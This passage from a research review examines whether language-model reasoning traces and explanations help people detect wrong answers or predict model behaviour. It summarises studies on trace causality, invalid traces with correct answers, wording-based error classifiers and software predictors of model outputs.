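A purely persuasive explanation raises both shares equally, so it is beneficial as long as C/V is less than b/(1 − b). This limit is 3 when the model is right 75% of the time, 9 at 90%, 19 at 95% and 99 at 99%. For the highlighting in the earlier experiment, the limits were about a third as high.

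The reply therefore easily holds for a homework question. It fails if the model is right 95% of the time but accepting a wrong answer does 50 times as much harm as rejecting a right one, as could happen with a structural calculation for a bridge. The relevant base rate is also the model's accuracy on the questions people need to check, which may be much lower than its average accuracy.

Even when persuasion improves results, a fixed policy may do better. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) compares people with a baseline of always following the human or always following the AI, whichever has the better expected result. Suppose a model is correct 90% of the time and people judge its answers as they did in the false-trust experiment. People who saw traces would judge 72% of answers correctly, while accepting every answer would be right 90% of the time. Reading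 the traces would beat both accepting everything and rejecting everything only if C were between about 5 and 12.5 times V. With the answer alone, that range would be only about 8 to 10 times V. The range widens when people get better at telling correct answers from wrong ones, but not when they are only persuaded to accept more of both.

When people replace a rejected answer with their own, the benefit of rejecting it also depends on their ability. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) shows mathematically that accuracy rises with reliance on the AI until people follow it in exactly those cases where it is more likely than they are to be right, then falls. People who follow every recommendation are exactly as accurate as the AI, as *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) points out.

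Checking also takes effort. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) describes a model in which a rational person may accept advice from an AI that is less accurate than they are, because solving the problem themselves would take more effort than the expected improvement is worth. This can be sensible when that person bears the consequences, but it is a problem when someone else does, such as a patient who gets the wrong treatment because a reviewer saved ten minutes by not checking.

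Fok and Weld argue that explanations help a person and an AI together do better than either would alone only if they make the AI's answer easy to verify. If an AI highlights a path through a maze, a person can follow it to the exit much faster than they could find a path themselves, and can reject it if it crosses a wall. This works even if the AI is often wrong. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) objects that an explanation can also be useful without directly showing whether the answer is right, because it may be statistically related to other information the person has. For instance, if a model's traces are hesitant more often when its answers are wrong, a hesitant trace could warn a reader who cannot check any of its steps.

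## Whether reasoning carries the needed information and people can read it

A model's intermediate outputs can help people predict its errors only if the outputs contain information about those errors and people can extract it. For example, hesitation in a reasoning trace helps only if it is more common when the answer is wrong and the reader notices it and knows what it means. When an experiment finds no benefit, either condition could have failed.

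*State over Tokens* (2025), a paper on the role of reasoning text in language models, describes one problem with what the text contains and another with how people interpret it. A trace can leave out factors that influenced the answer. Even when the relevant text is present, it may play a different part in the model's computation than a reader would assume.

### Which earlier step led to a later one

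In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can tell how the steps of a reasoning trace depend on one another. Two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, wrote the traces while solving 15 grade-school math problems. Each step was a single sentence.

To find out whether one step influenced a later one, the researchers deleted it, kept all the others, and had the model write the later step again. The model always chose the most probable next word, so only the deletion could have changed the result. Another language model compared the new step with the original. If the meaning was clearly different, the researchers counted the deleted step as a cause. They left out borderline cases.

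Eighty native English speakers with university degrees answered 50 questions based on these measurements. Each question showed the problem, the trace up to a "target" step, and four marked earlier steps, exactly one of which had influenced the target. As a hint, participants also saw how the target would have begun without that step.

In one question, a man named James runs three 60-meter sprints, three times a week. The target step is "Each sprint is 60 meters," and the four options are, in paraphrase:

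- **A:** James is doing sprints.
- **B:** He runs three sprints three times a week, and each one is 60 meters.
- **C:** Let me break this down step by step.
- **D:** First, let's understand the components.

The correct answer is C, because without it the model began a different sentence, about what to find first. B seems the natural choice because it contains the distance, but the model could still get the distance from the problem.

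Participants chose the right step 29.0% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Individual scores ranged from 12% to 48%. People with more education, a technical background or more experience with AI did no better, and neither did those who spent longer on a question.

People scored 37.8% on R1's traces but 20.9% on Qwen's, which is worse than guessing. These scores and the overall average imply that only 24 questions were about R1 and 26 about Qwen, so the difference may come from the particular questions. On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half of the participants chose the same step, and that step was correct ten times. Guessing would get at least ten of those 25 right about 7% of the time.

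Levy and colleagues conclude that people misunderstand how models use their reasoning text. Their result supports this for the sentence-by-sentence process that generated the text, but it is weaker evidence that people cannot follow the argument for the answer. For example, the solution requires James's distance, but the step that repeats it does not count as a cause because the distance is also in the problem. Some targets were not part of the argument, such as the remark "Wait, is that right?" This remark depended on the opening words "Okay, let's see", but a person checking the answer does not need to know that it did.

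The models also solved all 15 problems correctly, so there were no wrong answers to explain. Finding a mistake may be easier. In Lim and colleagues' comparison of six reasoning formats, people noticed more than 90% of the planted errors but often could not say what kind of error each one was.

*ReasoningFlow* (2026) found a similar mismatch without human participants. It compared the logical relations between steps, as expressed in the text, with the steps' causal influence on one another. To measure influence, the researchers blocked the model's attention to one step and calculated how much the probabilities of the words in a later step changed. The two agreed poorly, and most of the agreement came from the distance between steps. Distance also adds noise to this kind of measurement, so the method may account for part of the mismatch.

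### The traces people liked least

Raw traces are also unpleasant to read. In interviews by Chen and colleagues, who built the system for finding errors in long traces, people complained that the traces were long, repetitive and poorly structured. Several could not connect premises to conclusions when the model corrected itself or changed direction. To find errors, some checked the initial plan, others checked the key assumptions, and one looked for repetition as a sign that the model was struggling.

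*Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) compared how readable reasoning traces are with how useful they are for training other models. The traces accompanied questions about events that overlap in time. Four groups, each of 25 people, rated one type of trace per group on a five-point scale and reported how demanding the task was. The researchers also trained four small language models on each type.

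| Type of trace | Could follow each step | Consistent with the facts | Mental demand | Accuracy of models trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1's original trace | 3.46 | 3.34 | 4.65 | Highest for three of four models |
| Summary of R1's trace | 4.54 | 4.24 | 2.87 | In between |
| Explanation written afterwards | 4.28 | 4.29 | 2.92 | In between |
| Correct trace generated by a program | 4.84 | 4.84 | 2.31 | Lowest, along with deliberately incorrect traces |

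People rated R1's traces lowest on every measure of interpretability, but those traces were usually the best training material. The program's traces had the highest ratings and were among the worst for training. Bhambri and colleagues therefore recommend using traces to improve models and writing separate explanations for users.

That advice is sensible if the goal is a pleasant explanation, but the study did not test whether people could detect errors. In the false-trust experiment, people also rated R1's traces the least helpful, yet those who read them judged answers about as accurately as any other group. The success of training on R1's traces does not show that they contain more information about mistakes either, because the researchers trained models only on traces that had led to correct answers.

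### Right answers with invalid traces

Researchers need to know exactly which traces are flawed to measure how much a flaw reveals about the answer. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) uses artificial grade-school math problems for which a program can check every step. The program checks that each step uses the right quantities and correct arithmetic, and that the trace ends with the requested quantity.

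Researchers trained small language models (124 million parameters) only on valid traces, for problems that take up to 15 operations to solve, and then tested them on problems that take up to 23. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of the correct answers came with invalid traces.

A trace can contain an error and still reach the right answer. In one of the paper's problems, each salt marsh has 21 manatees and each manatee has 21 salivary glands. A later step should add the glands to the manatee's other organs. If the model added the number of manatees instead, it would use the wrong quantity but get the right total. A wrong value also has no effect on the answer if a later step multiplies it by zero. These two coincidences account for 353 of the 377 cases in which a step used the wrong inputs. They are unusually likely in this dataset because its arithmetic wraps around at 23, so only 23 values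 are possible.

Of the 750 invalid traces with correct answers on the hardest problems, 352 were invalid because they broke the required format and the program could not parse them. A human reader might not consider all of these to be reasoning errors.

The last column of the table uses the published counts to divide the share of wrong answers that have invalid traces by the share of right answers that do. A reader who sees an invalid trace should multiply their estimated odds that the answer is wrong by this ratio.

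| Operations needed | Answers right | Right answers with invalid traces | Wrong answers with invalid traces | Increase in the odds of an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% | 59.2% | about 120 times |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% | 80.8% | about 11 times |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% | 93.7% | about 3 times |

An invalid trace is thus strong evidence of an error on familiar problems but much weaker evidence on the hardest ones, where 42% of all answers were wrong, compared with 68% of answers with invalid traces. If another model were right 95% of the time, and its right and wrong answers each had invalid traces as often as this model's do, only about one in seven of its answers with invalid traces would be wrong, so a reader who rejected them all would mostly reject right answers.

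The traces still contain a lot of information, even on the hardest problems. Someone who predicted an error whenever the trace was invalid would be right about 81% of the time on a balanced sample. But the checking program has the correct solution to each problem, and a person who could check every step equally well would hardly need the model's answer. Someone who checked only for broken formatting, undefined names and bad arithmetic would miss just over half of the invalid traces that accompany right answers.

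In other experiments by Puduppully and colleagues, a trace's validity did not help predict whether the answer was right. They trained one model on traces in which they had scrambled the words of the first few sentences. It answered as accurately as the model trained on clean traces, but it also learned to write scrambled text, so none of its traces passed the check, whether the answer was right or wrong.

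These small models learned only one kind of puzzle, and the researchers warn against applying the percentages to leading models. Correct traces can also lead to wrong solutions. The researchers cite a question-answering experiment in which correct traces led to correct solutions on only 28% of test problems.

### Wording as a warning sign

Readers who cannot check the steps in a trace might still pick up clues from how it is written. In *CoRA*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how much information such clues contain by training a simple classifier to predict from surface features of the trace's language whether an answer was correct.

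They measured the classifier's success by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Like d′, it measures discrimination and does not depend on how often the model is right.

| Questions | Ministral 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
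|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 0.820 | 0.665 | 0.694 |
| Medicine | 0.588 | 0.552 | 0.537 |
| Elementary science | 0.610 | 0.495 | 0.560 |

Wording was a useful clue in math, especially for Ministral, but a poor one in medicine and science. With 500 test questions per subject, the margins of error are roughly 0.05 to 0.07, so several of the lower scores could be due to chance. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, an AUROC of 0.588 corresponds to a d′ of about 0.3. People who saw no display did roughly as well at predicting the failures of the image model that Ray and colleagues tested.

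Xiong and colleagues suggest that correctness in medicine and science depends more on knowledge than on visible patterns in the text. A model that has learned a false medical fact can state it as fluently as a true one. In math, these patterns may partly reflect how hard the problem was, which a reader could often judge without the trace.

Training can strengthen or weaken these clues. Rewarding Qwen2.5 only for correct answers lowered its AUROC in math from 0.665 to 0.592. The paper's method, which also rewards the model for giving reasons that justify its confidence, raised it to 0.741. The effects outside math were mixed. Readers who have learned to recognize a model's warning signs may therefore have to relearn them after an update.

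### Software that predicts a model's answers

Experiments with software predictors can be much larger than experiments with people. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used five language models to predict the behavior of 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. Four of the five predictors were also among the 18. The task was output prediction, which worked as follows in the medical version:

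1. A model decides whether a patient has heart disease and explains its answer.
2. A predictor sees the patient's description, the model's answer, and a second patient who differs in one or two respects. It predicts the model's answer for the second patient.
3. The predictor makes the same prediction with the explanation available.
4. The model answers the second question, which shows whether each prediction was correct.

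The researchers used 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, covering topics such as income, employment and moral dilemmas. They measured the benefit of the explanations by the normalized simulatability gain (NSG):

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation) / (1 − accuracy without explanation).

The denominator is the predictors' error rate without explanations, so NSG is the share of those errors that explanations remove. For Gemma 3 4B, explanations raised the predictors' average accuracy from 70.37% to 81.19%, which gives an NSG of 10.82 / 29.63 = 36.5%. This was the highest of the 18 values, and the lowest was 11.0%, for the very small Qwen 3 0.6B.

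The explanations helped the predictors, but most of the benefit was not specific to the model that wrote them. Mayne and colleagues also gave predictors explanations from a different model that had reached the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, NSG was 35.9% with the model's own explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes. In every family, the substitutes provided roughly nine-tenths or more of the gain. The difference was small but consistent, and the researchers take it as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack.

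Explanations could also mislead. In 5.8% to 15.1% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Some predictors might have been wrong even without an explanation, so these percentages do not measure how often explanations caused the errors.

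Raw reasoning traces were less useful than explanations written for users. In a comparison using the Qwen 3 models, the traces averaged 722 words and the explanations 135. The researchers suggest that useful information is harder to find in a long trace, so length may be a problem for software as well as people.

The size of the gain depended on the predictor. The fourth column of the table is calculated from the second and third. The last column shows how often a predictor expected the model's answer to change when it stayed the same.

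| Predictor | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Errors removed | Changes wrongly predicted (without → with) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 76.9% | 34% | 38.8% → 20.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9% | 77.8% | 33% | 35.4% → 18.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2% | 79.5% | 36% | 29.9% → 14.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9% | 83.2% | 24% | 21.0% → 13.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% | 84.2% | 23% | 17.2% → 11.8% |

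The two strongest predictors benefited least, even in proportion to the errors they had left to correct. Without explanations, the weaker predictors tended to predict that any change in the patient would change the answer, and part of the gain came from correcting this bias. People may not share it, in which case the same explanations would help them less.

Hong and Roth also found that the benefit of explanations depends on the predictor's ability. Explanations raised their weaker software judge's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and their stronger judge's by about 15. Step-by-step reasoning was no more useful than a justification written after the answer. Explanations also helped people, but we can't infer how large the human gain should be from the software judges, because one judge gained twice as much as the other.

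### Agents that reproduced a human ranking

In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022), Chen, Johnson and colleagues proposed using software predictors more modestly, to choose which explanations are worth testing on people. For each type of explanation, they trained a separate program, called an agent, on examples to answer the question that human participants would face.

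One test compared the agents with the people in Hase and Bansal's experiment who had predicted a classifier's output from tables. Both groups were most accurate with LIME explanations, less accurate with Anchor, and least accurate without explanations. Depending on how many training examples they had, the agents were 94% to 100% accurate with LIME, 89% to 95% with Anchor, and 82% to 89% without explanations. The people averaged 81.9%, 75.8% and 70.7%, respectively.

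This agreement is less impressive because the human averages had margins of error of 7 to 9 points, which makes their order uncertain. The agents also had an easier task, because they saw an explanation of every test input and could learn to read the output from LIME's weights. In one of Hase and Bansal's two tests, people had to predict new outputs without seeing explanations for them.

The researchers' own experiments are better evidence, because people and agents saw the same kinds of material. In the first task, both groups predicted whether increasing a certain feature would increase a model's output. In the second, they judged whether a model was trained on data with a particular defect. SHAP, like LIME, scores each feature's influence on an output. A GAM is a model that adds up a separate effect for each feature. The table shows the agents' results with the most training examples in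 the first task and the most data per question in the second. Each human average comes from 20 people.

| Information provided | Increase a feature: agent | Increase a feature: people | Find the defect: agent | Find the defect: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% | 100% | 67.4% |
| GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% | 100% | 64.4% |
| No explanation | 60.3% | 48.6% | 67.3% | 40.7% |

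The explanations that gave agents a large advantage also helped people, and the best one differed by task. Agents can therefore help researchers avoid spending money on displays that are unlikely to work. Smaller differences in agents' scores did not show up in people's scores. In the first task, agents did slightly better with SHAP than with no explanation, while people did slightly worse, although both human scores were close to chance.

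### What software can establish about people

When software predicts successfully from a display, the display contains usable information, but people may not be able to use it. In the defect task, LIME helped software agents reach 76% accuracy, while people with LIME scored 48%. Similarly, the network that predicted Vicki's failures with 81% accuracy detected signs that no display made visible to people.

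When a predictor fails, the information may be missing, or the predictor may be unable to use it. People have knowledge about the world that a small program lacks. For instance, a person can see that an attention map has missed a dog, but a program trained only on maps cannot. A failure is stronger evidence that the information is missing when the predictor had plenty of training and everything that people would have, including the original question or image.

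Large language models have more of this background knowledge, but they may predict a model well because they resemble it, as Poché and colleagues found with simulators that reproduced many of a classifier's errors without any explanations. Comparing accuracy with and without explanations removes part of this advantage. The remaining gain still does not measure what people would learn, because a person with different knowledge would make different prediction errors before seeing the explanations.

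Predicting a model's output is also different from knowing whether the output is right. Researchers could test both abilities with a few hundred of the cases Mayne and colleagues used, since most of their datasets record what happened to each patient, employee or customer. People would predict the model's answer and then say whether it was right, with and without the explanation.
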